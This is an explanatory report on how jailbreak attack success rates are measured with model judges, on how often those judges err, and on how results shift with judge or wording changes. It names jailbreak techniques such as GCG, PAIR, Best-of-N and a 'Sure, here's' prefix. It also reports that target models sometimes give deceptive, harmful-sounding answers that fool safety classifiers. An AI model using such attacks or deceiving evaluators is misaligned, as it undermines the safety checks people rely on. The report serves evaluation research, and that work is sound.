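# Combining model-graded safety tests with independent evidence to judge an AI system's security

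## What does a model-graded safety test measure?

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with harmful tasks such as writing malware. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and monitoring. Some users look for wordings that get past these defences, known as jailbreaks. Developers and outside researchers look for them too, hoping to find the weak points first, a practice called red teaming. One campaign can produce tens of thousands of responses, so testers often use a second language model to label each response as harmful or harmless. The share of attacks that it labels successful then serves as a measure of the first model's safety.

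Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses safety tests to help decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to ship with it and what its next round of safety training should address, according to the company's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026). The guidance warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it." When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

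The same guidance separates safety tests from tests of ability. A safety test measures how readily a model does harm or helps someone else do it, including both the chance that an answer leads to harm and how severe that harm would be. The person asking may want something harmful, or may innocently ask for a drug dose, where a wrong answer could injure someone. Security testing is mostly about people who want the harmful output and will work to get it.

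### One test from end to end

A test starts from something an attacker might want. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a phishing website, a fake page that steals passwords. The tester can send the request as it is or alter it, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or by encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. The model being tested, called the target model, responds. A judge model then reads the request and the response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

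The attack success rate, or ASR, is the average of those labels. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it so that the judge is visible in the formula:

ASR(E) = (1/N) Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of attack attempts, xᵢ is the i-th attack prompt, M(xᵢ) is the target model's response to it, and E is the judge. If a tester sends 1,000 prompts and the judge returns 1 for 180 of the responses, the ASR is 18%. The target model affects the ASR only through the labels that E assigns to its responses, so a different judge can produce a different ASR from the same responses. Erez and colleagues illustrate this with a response that a keyword rule counted as a successful attack but a language model correctly classified as a refusal.

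Software can run the whole test unattended. Erez and colleagues used Garak, a free scanner that sends prepared attacks to a model and scores the responses. They ran 25 categories of attack against three target models, with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times, producing about 23,000 prompt-response pairs.

### Keyword rules, classifiers and general models

The simplest grader is a keyword rule rather than a model. It searches the response for set phrases, such as "I cannot help with that", and scores it accordingly. Such rules are fast, cost almost nothing, and score the same response the same way every time. Rules make up 82% of the graders built into Garak. But they catch only the patterns someone thought to write down, so a refusal in unfamiliar words may count as a successful attack.

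Trained classifiers are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples to recognise harmful text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of such judges, lists several common ones, including Llama Guard, WildGuard and the classifier that accompanies HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Some classifiers return a score instead of a label. The audit's first filter, a version of the StrongREJECT judge, rates each response between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated anything above 0.5 as harmful. That cut-off is part of the test's protocol, which covers every choice apart from the target model and the judge: prompts, attacks, number of attempts, thresholds and scoring rule.

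A tester can also give a general-purpose model written grading instructions. Erez and colleagues gave Grok-4.1 a general description of what counts as a successful attack and asked it for a yes-or-no decision. This is the most flexible arrangement, since the tester can change the criterion by rewriting the instructions, but it also makes the verdicts depend on their wording. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, notes that model graders can give different answers on different runs and need calibration against human graders. Anthropic's advice to grant applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, suggests using a different model for scoring than the one under test, and lists a model grading itself or related models among the common faults.

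Model judges became standard mainly because they are cheaper than human readers. Some attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts at a single request. The researchers obtained human labels only for responses that the automatic judge had already marked as harmful, 6,642 in total, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. Replacing all of Garak's default graders with Grok-4.1 added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost under $15. Human readers could not match that price, and a developer may want to repeat the scan after every change to the model.

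### Counting a judge's mistakes

Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are human labels treated as correct. The counts below are for a hypothetical test of 1,000 responses.

| | Really harmful | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels harmful | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Judge labels harmless | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

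- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless: 810 of 900, also 90%.
- Precision is the share of responses labelled harmful that really are harmful: 90 of 180, or 50%.
- The base rate is how common harmful responses are in the material: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

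The judge is right nine times out of ten on both kinds of response, and yet half of its alarms are false and the ASR comes out at 18% when the true rate is 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If α is the true success rate, then on average

ASR = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

which for the table is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The second term is the share of false alarms, and it grows as the target model gets safer. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 responses were harmful. The same judge would catch 9 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so precision would fall to about 8% and the ASR would be 10.8%, more than ten times the true figure. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. Only the base rate has changed, which is why a precision measured on one body of text cannot simply be carried over to another.

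MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses model judges to monitor millions of messages a month for failures of safety, tone and teaching quality. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct at first. The company then counted a flag only when several runs of a judge agreed, chose a judge model for each task and softened the grading instructions. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a prepared set of the worst failures. That result is reassuring about blatant failures but much less so about subtle ones.

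A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two target models that both yield to exactly half of the attacks, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each, but the ASRs are 46% and 60%. Solving the formula for the judge's error rates gives a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on one model's responses, and 90% and 70% on the other's. A reader comparing the two ASRs would conclude that one model is safer, when only the judge's errors differ. The example is hypothetical, but human checks of real judges have found errors large enough to distort comparisons in the same way.

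A likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change the odds that a system is unsafe. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. If 60% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones fail a test, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 3 and triples the odds that the system is unsafe. A pass has a ratio of 0.5 (40% divided by 80%) and halves those odds.

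The same arithmetic applies to a single conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 78. That is strong evidence, but the probability that a flagged conversation is harmful also depends on the base rate. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Because the reference labels came from another model and not from people, the 78% strictly measures agreement between two models.

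### From a success rate to a security posture

Erez and colleagues observe that people often read the ASR as a reflection of a system's security posture, and that it influences which models they choose and deploy. Security posture is broader than the ASR. It is how well a deployed system, with all its safeguards, withstands the attackers it is likely to face. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several layers of work, from usage policies and model training to real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse. Even if a jailbreak works on the model, a filter may block the response or a team may close the user's account.

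Claims about posture also need a threat model, which specifies the attackers the system has to withstand. Chouldechova and colleagues divide it into a criterion for a successful attack, a distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and information. A system can be secure against a teenager with a free account but not against a funded criminal group with months to spend, so the two threats require different tests.

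Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats a safety test as a laboratory experiment, which measures behaviour under specific conditions and supports wider claims only with further evidence. Picking the capital of Laos from a list of four cities is one thing, and recalling it unaided is another. By the same reasoning, getting from an ASR to a security posture takes a chain of inferences, any of which can fail:

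1. The judge's labels match the success criterion. The formula above shows how far the ASR drifts when they do not.
2. Meeting the criterion means real harm. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even where the malicious code would not have run. An attacker gains little from code like that.
3. The prompts represent what attackers want. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test set, and found one whose fulfilment would clearly break the policy of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.
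4. The number of attempts resembles real persistence. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a rate based on single attempts says little about someone who can keep asking.
5. The simulated attackers are as capable as the real ones. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* conceded that the company might in future have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its methods at the time could simulate.
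6. The thing tested is the thing deployed. Anthropic's advice to grant applicants is not to test through the programming interface when the claim concerns a consumer chatbot, because the two can behave differently. Companies also update their models, sometimes without notice, and an old score may describe a model that no longer exists.

Several of these steps concern people and circumstances outside the test. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asks whether access to a model makes a malicious actor more likely to succeed, and whether the user's expertise makes a difference. A judge given only a prompt and a response cannot answer either question.

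Assessors therefore draw on four sources of evidence. Automated grading, the method described so far, covers thousands of responses cheaply and lets a developer repeat the same test after each change. In human review, people read a sample of the responses and provide the reference labels for checking a judge, as well as expertise where the line between harmful and harmless is hard to draw. In adversarial testing, skilled people or automated attackers try to get past the system's defences, adjusting their methods as they learn what fails. Deployment telemetry consists of records of real use, such as monitoring flags, abuse investigations, user reports and incidents. It can reveal problems that no tester thought of, though usually after they have affected someone.

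Anthropic's guide for engineers compares such a combination to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer stops what slips through the holes in another. This works only to the extent that the sources are independent, so that their holes are in different places. The sources often overlap more than their names suggest. For example, the self-assessment monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe produces deployment telemetry, but a language model writes the assessments and may misread the same conversations that a judge model misreads in the laboratory.

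## How often is a single judge wrong, and in which direction?

Published estimates of a judge's accuracy range from below 50%, worse than a coin toss, to about 96%. Much of that gap seems to come from which responses researchers gave the judge to label, and some from the judge itself. Some judges mostly raise false alarms, which inflates the ASR, while others mostly miss harm, which makes the target model look safer than it is.

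### An audit with results near chance

Some of the lowest figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench's test set of 400 and put them to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

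They used five attacks. Direct prompting sends the unaltered request repeatedly. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, and GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the search. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target model's answers. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the prompt's text and collects a very large number of responses.

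People then rated responses from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance. The researchers counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful, which included partial answers with caveats. They labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They rechecked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them. Of the 6,642 responses, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these shares as 78% and 22% respectively, which cannot be right, but the counts fit its remark that responses became rarer as the harm rating rose. Since the StrongREJECT filter had flagged all of these responses, its precision on this material was about 22%.

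The audit then tested four other judges, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on 2,746 of the responses. For each pairing of attack and target model, half the responses were harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. The judges did little better on average, though the paper reports their accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

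A badly placed threshold can make a good judge look poor, so the researchers also checked how well the scores ranked the responses. The usual measure is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, which is too low for any threshold to make it reliable.

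The researchers' explanation is that developers validate judges on one kind of material and testers use them on another. They describe three shifts:

- **Attack shift.** Attacks can produce garbled or oddly worded responses, unlike the harmful text on which the judge learned its task.
- **Model shift.** Target models write in different ways, and a judge that reads one well may misread another.
- **Subject-matter shift**, which the paper calls data shift. Explicit violence is easier to recognise than subtle propaganda.

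How hard an attack is to judge also depends on the model being attacked. Direct prompting was among the hardest attacks to judge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses but considerably easier on Gemma-27B's, so an error rate measured for an attack on one model may not hold for the same attack on another.

Other work has found the second and third shifts separately. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-4.1-mini judged responses from five target models. It agreed with people on 91% of the responses that it had written itself, but on only 13% of those from DeepSeek-7B. Every disagreement on DeepSeek-7B's responses was harm that GPT-4.1-mini had missed. As for subject matter, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with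 violence.

### Why attacks with many attempts collect false alarms

An attack on a request usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that draws 10,000 harmless responses will produce about ten false alarms. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. The test will then record a broken safeguard even though every response was harmless.

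Best-of-N is the most exposed of the five attacks to judge errors because it samples the most. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest judge-reported ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers adjusted for the judge's precision. GCG-REINFORCE carries a related risk because a search guided by a judge's scores may find text that the judge overrates instead of more harmful text. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks went on, although the StrongREJECT filter probably hid some real progress by removing most of the early refusals.

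The researchers suggest continuing to collect responses after the first one is flagged. At a precision of 22%, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success. With ten flagged responses to the same request, the chance that at least one is real rises to 92% if the errors are independent. They often will not be, since a judge that misgrades one response to a request is likely to misgrade others.

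### How far the audit's figures reach

The near-chance accuracy applies to a selected and difficult sample, not to everything a target model produces in a test. StrongREJECT had flagged every response in the sample, so it contains few of the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, and its harmless half consists entirely of responses that StrongREJECT had misjudged. The sample also excludes harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so the accuracy figures do not cover them.

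A judge's measured accuracy depends on which responses are counted. Suppose nine out of ten responses in an ordinary test are plain refusals, and a judge labels all of those correctly but only about 55% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%. A researcher could truthfully report that the judge is 95% accurate overall, or that it is barely better than chance on responses other than plain refusals.

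*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports a similar pattern within a single study. A human annotator who could not see the automated labels agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 randomly drawn responses. The annotator also checked 25 responses to particular kinds of unusual input, which the judge had labelled either as safe or as a failure to understand the prompt, and agreed with 15 of those labels. The judge had reported high confidence in every label, so its confidence did not help identify the errors.

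Difficult cases affect security measurements out of proportion to their number. Plain refusals such as "I can't help with that" are easy to recognise without a judge, so the ASR depends on how the judge labels the other responses.

The audit has other limits. All four judges were open models or classifiers, and the target models were fairly small. The researchers left out proprietary models partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful text for judging. They also did not test target models with special defences. Some of these defences make a model produce nonsense in response to an unsafe request, which might confuse a judge further.

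### Judges that miss most of the harm

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small open models that had general grading instructions. All four judged the same 596 responses. Three people had also labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The published figures imply that people found about 270 of the responses harmful, a true rate of 45%. The last column below is calculated from that rate and each judge's precision and sensitivity.

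| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity (recall) | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier catches nearly all harmful responses and somewhat overstates the attack success rate (ASR). The general models rarely call a response harmful, but they are usually right when they do. A tester who compared the four judges only on precision would rank Qwen2.5-7B first, although it misses more than four fifths of the harmful responses.

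These results are too limited to judge general models as a whole. The largest of the three has about 7 billion parameters, and Gao ran them all in a compressed form on one modest graphics processor, without tuning the grading instructions. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench assembled these responses to validate the classifier. Gao left the strongest proprietary models to later work.

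*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) had eight models sort the same responses into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Among 900 responses from Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B found no cases of compliance, while Claude Opus 5 found 179. Yet Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the study's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the responses, because most were clear refusals.

Cohen's kappa, a measure that many of these studies report, is meant to expose this sort of agreement. It is

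κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each party uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Llama-3.1-8B's kappa was 0.45, which means that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 60% of the responses. The 91% agreement in *MultiBreak* corresponds to a kappa of only 0.54.

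Three small models in the study mostly moved harmful answers into the "evasive" category, especially answers written as fiction or historical accounts, apparently because the grading instructions mentioned these forms as typical of evasion. Model size does not explain everything, since a 20-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering found slightly more compliance than a related model six times as large.

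The stronger judges may also have missed some harm. Four people labelled samples of the responses, and their labels suggest compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2% for the two main target models, compared with 22.0% and 19.9% when Claude Opus 5 was the judge. The human figures are rough because, after weighting, the samples are only as informative as 59 and 33 randomly chosen responses, and because the annotators had two extra categories to choose from.

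### Changes of style

If a judge responds to how an answer sounds, rewording the answer should change the verdict even when the harm stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 responses, half of them harmful. Before any rewording, WildGuard labelled 93% correctly, Llama Guard 3 92%, the HarmBench classifier 83% and ShieldGemma 70%. A language model then rewrote the responses as bullet points, news and stories. People who labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time.

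The judges were less consistent. When the harmful responses were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 out of 50 instead of 6. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 erred in the other direction, raising three more false alarms. Bullet points made all four judges very slightly more accurate. With 50 harmful responses, a change of one or two means little, but the HarmBench classifier's twelve extra misses are hard to attribute to chance because it saw the same content both times.

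Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied a different task, in which the judge sees two responses and picks the safer one. They showed 11 models two copies of the same answer, one of which began with an apology. The correct verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, and most of the other models also tended to prefer it, though one, Command R, tended to prefer the other copy. Refusals usually open with an apology, so a judge can do well on ordinary test data by wrongly treating apologies as a sign of safety, and its results on that data will not reveal the error.

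The effect was smaller in the realistic case, where the two answers came from different target models. Adding apologies to one model's answers then raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The order of the two answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points, but that problem does not arise when a judge reads one response at a time.

These judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of comparisons, and on fewer than 60% of those about self-harm. Judges that agreed more with people were no more resistant to apologies or changes of order. Some judges also gave different verdicts when the same run was repeated. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, even at a setting that should remove randomness. All 11 models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges, but the study still gives a reason to test a judge on reworded responses as well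 as labelled ones.

People can also deceive judges to get the result they want, so a low ASR is weaker evidence when someone who wants it low could shape the responses.

### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

A judge can also mistake a harmful tone for harmful content. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, *Strategic dishonesty can undermine AI safety evaluations of frontier LLMs* (Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) found that target models sometimes produce deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers. The same audit cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which a large share of supposed jailbreaks contained invented or practically useless instructions. The judges in those studies relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge.

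Whether this is the judge's mistake depends on the success criterion. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of criteria. The loosest counts any non-refusal as a success, even if the answer is wrong. The strictest requires an answer that is relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. The loosest criterion makes sense for testing whether a safeguard held, since a model that tried to help and got the chemistry wrong may get it right next time. The strictest is better for estimating what an attacker would gain.

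The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged only whether a response complied, so the paper's figures don't count it as an error when a judge flags a compliant but useless response. If the labellers had also required usefulness, fewer than 1,437 of the flagged responses would have been real successes, and StrongREJECT's precision would have been below 22%.

### Audits that found good agreement

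By contrast, judges did well in some recent studies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that consult a collection of documents before answering. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response matched a written summary of the unsafe answer. On a sample of 100 responses, it agreed with one annotator 96% of the time and with the other 95%, while the annotators agreed with each other 97% of the time. The judge returned no label for 5% of the full set of 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted those as non-matches. If any of them did match, the reported match rate is too low.

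*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six ways of judging responses against two sets of human labels. Five of the six need a general-purpose model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them came from the method. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions, scores the response on each and combines the scores. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in one set and 95.2% of the 330 in the other.

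The second result is more impressive. That set contains no refusals, so easy cases cannot have inflated the accuracy, and it came from the makers of a rival judge. But only 73 of its 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 78%. The JailbreakBench judge, which asks for a single overall verdict, reached 85.5% accuracy, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks.

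Other audits of 2026 models found slightly lower agreement with human labels. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with research misconduct, GPT-5.5 matched the majority of three annotators on 90.8% of 997 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5% of the 973 responses for which it returned a usable label. Both models and the human annotators did worst on requests with a hidden purpose. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test using everyday conversations that include images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's safety labels on 269 of 300 randomly chosen cases, or 89.7%.

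*EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how models recognise and respond to physical risks. On one of its two sets of tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 served as judges and were given reference answers. Each passed 3 of the 51 responses (5.9%) that two human experts had failed.

Disagreement between people limits how high such figures can go. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. By that measure the judge was about as good as another person, although 86.7% is lower than the figures above.

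### What differs between the studies

Four of the studies tested the HarmBench classifier, so the judge is the same in every row below. (The last row gives its results on direct prompting.)

| Study | Responses judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from the classifier's own validation set | 90% |
| Mu | 400 from five attacks, refusals included | 88% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100, half of them harmful | 83% |
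| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | responses that another judge had flagged, half of them harmful | 45% to 58% |

The judge did not change, so the drop in the last row must come from the material and the labelling. We can't tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from StrongREJECT's filter and how much comes from the attacks and target models.

Accuracy also depends on the quality of the judge. Older classifiers produced the near-chance results, and small general models had the worst misses. Most judges that scored above 90% were large recent models or broke the task into parts. A written reference answer also helps, because checking whether a response matches a known answer is easier than deciding whether it is dangerous. Testers can write one when a request has a predictable answer, but many attacks have no single expected result.

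*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) comes closest to testing a stronger judge on a difficult sample, because it deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges had disagreed. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, labelled 103 of 132 responses correctly (78%), and Llama Guard labelled 102 correctly. Both scores are well above chance but well below 95%. The sample excluded the most contentious cases, the 108 of the original 240 responses that two human raters had agreed were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. None of these audits tested a 2026 frontier model on the kind of sample that *A Coin Flip for Safety* used, so they don't show how well such a model would handle it.

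The way people produce the reference labels can also raise the agreement figures. *DailySafe* inspected the cases where the judge and the human labels disagreed. If people re-examine only those cases, agreement can rise but never fall, because some disagreements will become agreements while cases where both made the same mistake stay unchanged.

### Which way the ASR moves

The HarmBench classifier in Gao's test and StrongREJECT in the March audit both counted too many successes. So did WildGuard in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), where it labelled many refusals as compliance and few compliant responses as refusals. The small general models counted too few. GPT-4o-mini did too, though only mildly, in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), where it agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses and its errors were mostly missed harm. That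 paper compares safety training methods and notes that missed harm shrinks the measured gap between a worse method and a better one, because the worse method has more harm to miss.

Errors in both directions can also cancel out. On the set without refusals, Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged 85 responses, 30 of them false alarms, and missed 18 real successes. Its ASR would have been 26%, fairly close to the true rate of 22%. But more than a third of the flagged responses were not jailbreaks, so anyone using them to decide what to fix would waste a good deal of effort.

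Whether a judge overstates or understates the attack success rate depends on both its error rates and how many attacks actually succeed. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how easily jailbreaks succeed against leading models, for the research organisation FAR.AI. Their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores a response for compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal and how much of the expected harmful content it contains, and the response counts as a success only if all three scores pass a cut-off. The researchers checked the judge on 600 human-labelled responses from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and re-examined every disagreement without showing the labellers the earlier verdicts. The judge agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, probably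 because a response had to pass all three cut-offs.

This judge's missed successes and false alarms balance when about 9% of attacks truly succeed. It overstates the ASR below that rate, which makes a target model look worse than it is, and understates it above. If half of all attacks truly succeeded, the judge would report about 39%. If only 1% succeeded, it would report about 3%, because false alarms would outnumber the successes it found. The judge therefore understates the difference between a well-defended model and a poorly defended one.

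The leaderboard's main result is a count of "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The judge missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If its error rates were the same across fields, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. Although the error rates vary by field, the counts from random search, 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are more likely to be too low than too high.

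## Does the conclusion survive a change of judge or protocol?

An imperfect judge can still support a sound conclusion if its mistakes do not affect that conclusion. People mainly use test results to estimate a system's attack success rate (ASR), to rank systems by safety, or to decide whether a system passes a release limit, such as an ASR below 10%. If a judge adds five percentage points to every system's ASR, all the rates are wrong and a pass may become a fail, but the ranking stays the same. A judge that misreads one system's style can get most of the rates right and still rank that system incorrectly.

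### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every response 12 times, each time with differently worded instructions. All 12 versions defined harm as specific, usable information that enables the harmful act. In some, the judge had to check a response claim by claim, and in others it had to assess the response as a whole. Some gave the judge an expert persona. The versions otherwise differed only in phrasing.

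The last column below applies a hypothetical limit of 10% to Zhang's results.

| Target model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Wordings that put it above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 12 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 9 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0 of 12 |

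The rates were the least stable result. DeepSeek V3's rate nearly tripled from the most lenient wording to the strictest. With a 10% limit, the verdict would depend on the wording for three of the six models.

The ranking was more stable. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the number of pairs of systems they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The average tau between wordings was 0.89, which for six models (15 pairs) corresponds to an average of less than one reversed pair. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every wording. The reversals were between models with similar rates. When Zhang randomly redrew the set of requests 1,000 times, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording in 84% of the draws.

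Requests about copyrighted text make up a quarter of the set and seem to account for most of the variation. Their measured rate varied by 39.6 points across the wordings, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. A security test without copyright requests may therefore be much less sensitive to wording than the table suggests, at least with this judge. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording gives the most accurate rates.

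### A change of judge in a vulnerability scanner

Erez and colleagues made a more drastic change. For each of the 25 attack categories that they ran in Garak, they kept the target models' responses and compared the labels from Garak's own graders with those from Grok-4.1. Their measure is the disagreement rate:

D = (1/N) Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

Here yᵢ is the response to prompt xᵢ, E₁ and E₂ are the two judges, and the term in braces is 1 when their labels differ and 0 when they match. If two judges differ on 15 of 100 responses, D is 0.15. The researchers treated a D above 0.05 as a sign that the ASR might depend on the judge. On average across the three target models, 22 of the 25 categories exceeded that level and six exceeded 0.50. D ranged from 0.013 for the "Continuation" category to 0.97 for "Misleading".

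The two ASRs can be close even when D is high. In a set of 100 responses, if each judge flags ten that the other passes, D is 0.20 but the ASRs are identical. The ASRs cannot differ by more than D, so a low D guarantees similar ASRs, although both judges may be making the same mistakes. D alone does not establish whether a ranking of systems is stable, because that depends on whether changing the judge affects some systems more than others.

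Most of Garak's graders are keyword rules, so this comparison is mostly between rules and a model judge. It is weaker evidence about what happens when one competent model judge replaces another. Some of the rules were plainly unsuited to their task. To check which labels were right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier labels. On "Misleading", the rules' labels matched GPT-5.2's on 2% of responses, while Grok-4.1's matched on 94%. On a category of requests for malicious software, the figures were 21% and 95%.

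Across all 22 categories, Garak's graders matched GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses and Grok-4.1 on 89%. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with another model's labels. The human check covered only 200 responses, all labelled by the paper's first author. GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of those labels, raising ten false alarms and missing four successful attacks. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 also followed similar general instructions, which may have made their labels more similar.

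According to the paper, ASR can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. This figure comes from comparing the two language models, Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2, and does not involve the keyword rules. The researchers put an error bar around each ASR from Grok-4.1, extending in each direction by the share of responses on which the two models disagreed. The bar shows a worst case, because the ASR would move by the full 33 points only if every disagreement went the same way.

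In four of the 22 categories, Garak's own graders matched GPT-5.2 more often than Grok-4.1 did, so those categories didn't need a new judge. Replacing the few worst graders raised overall agreement from 72% to 81.9% for an extra 15 cents per scan, and replacing a further group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. A tester can use D to find the categories where a closer look is worth the money.
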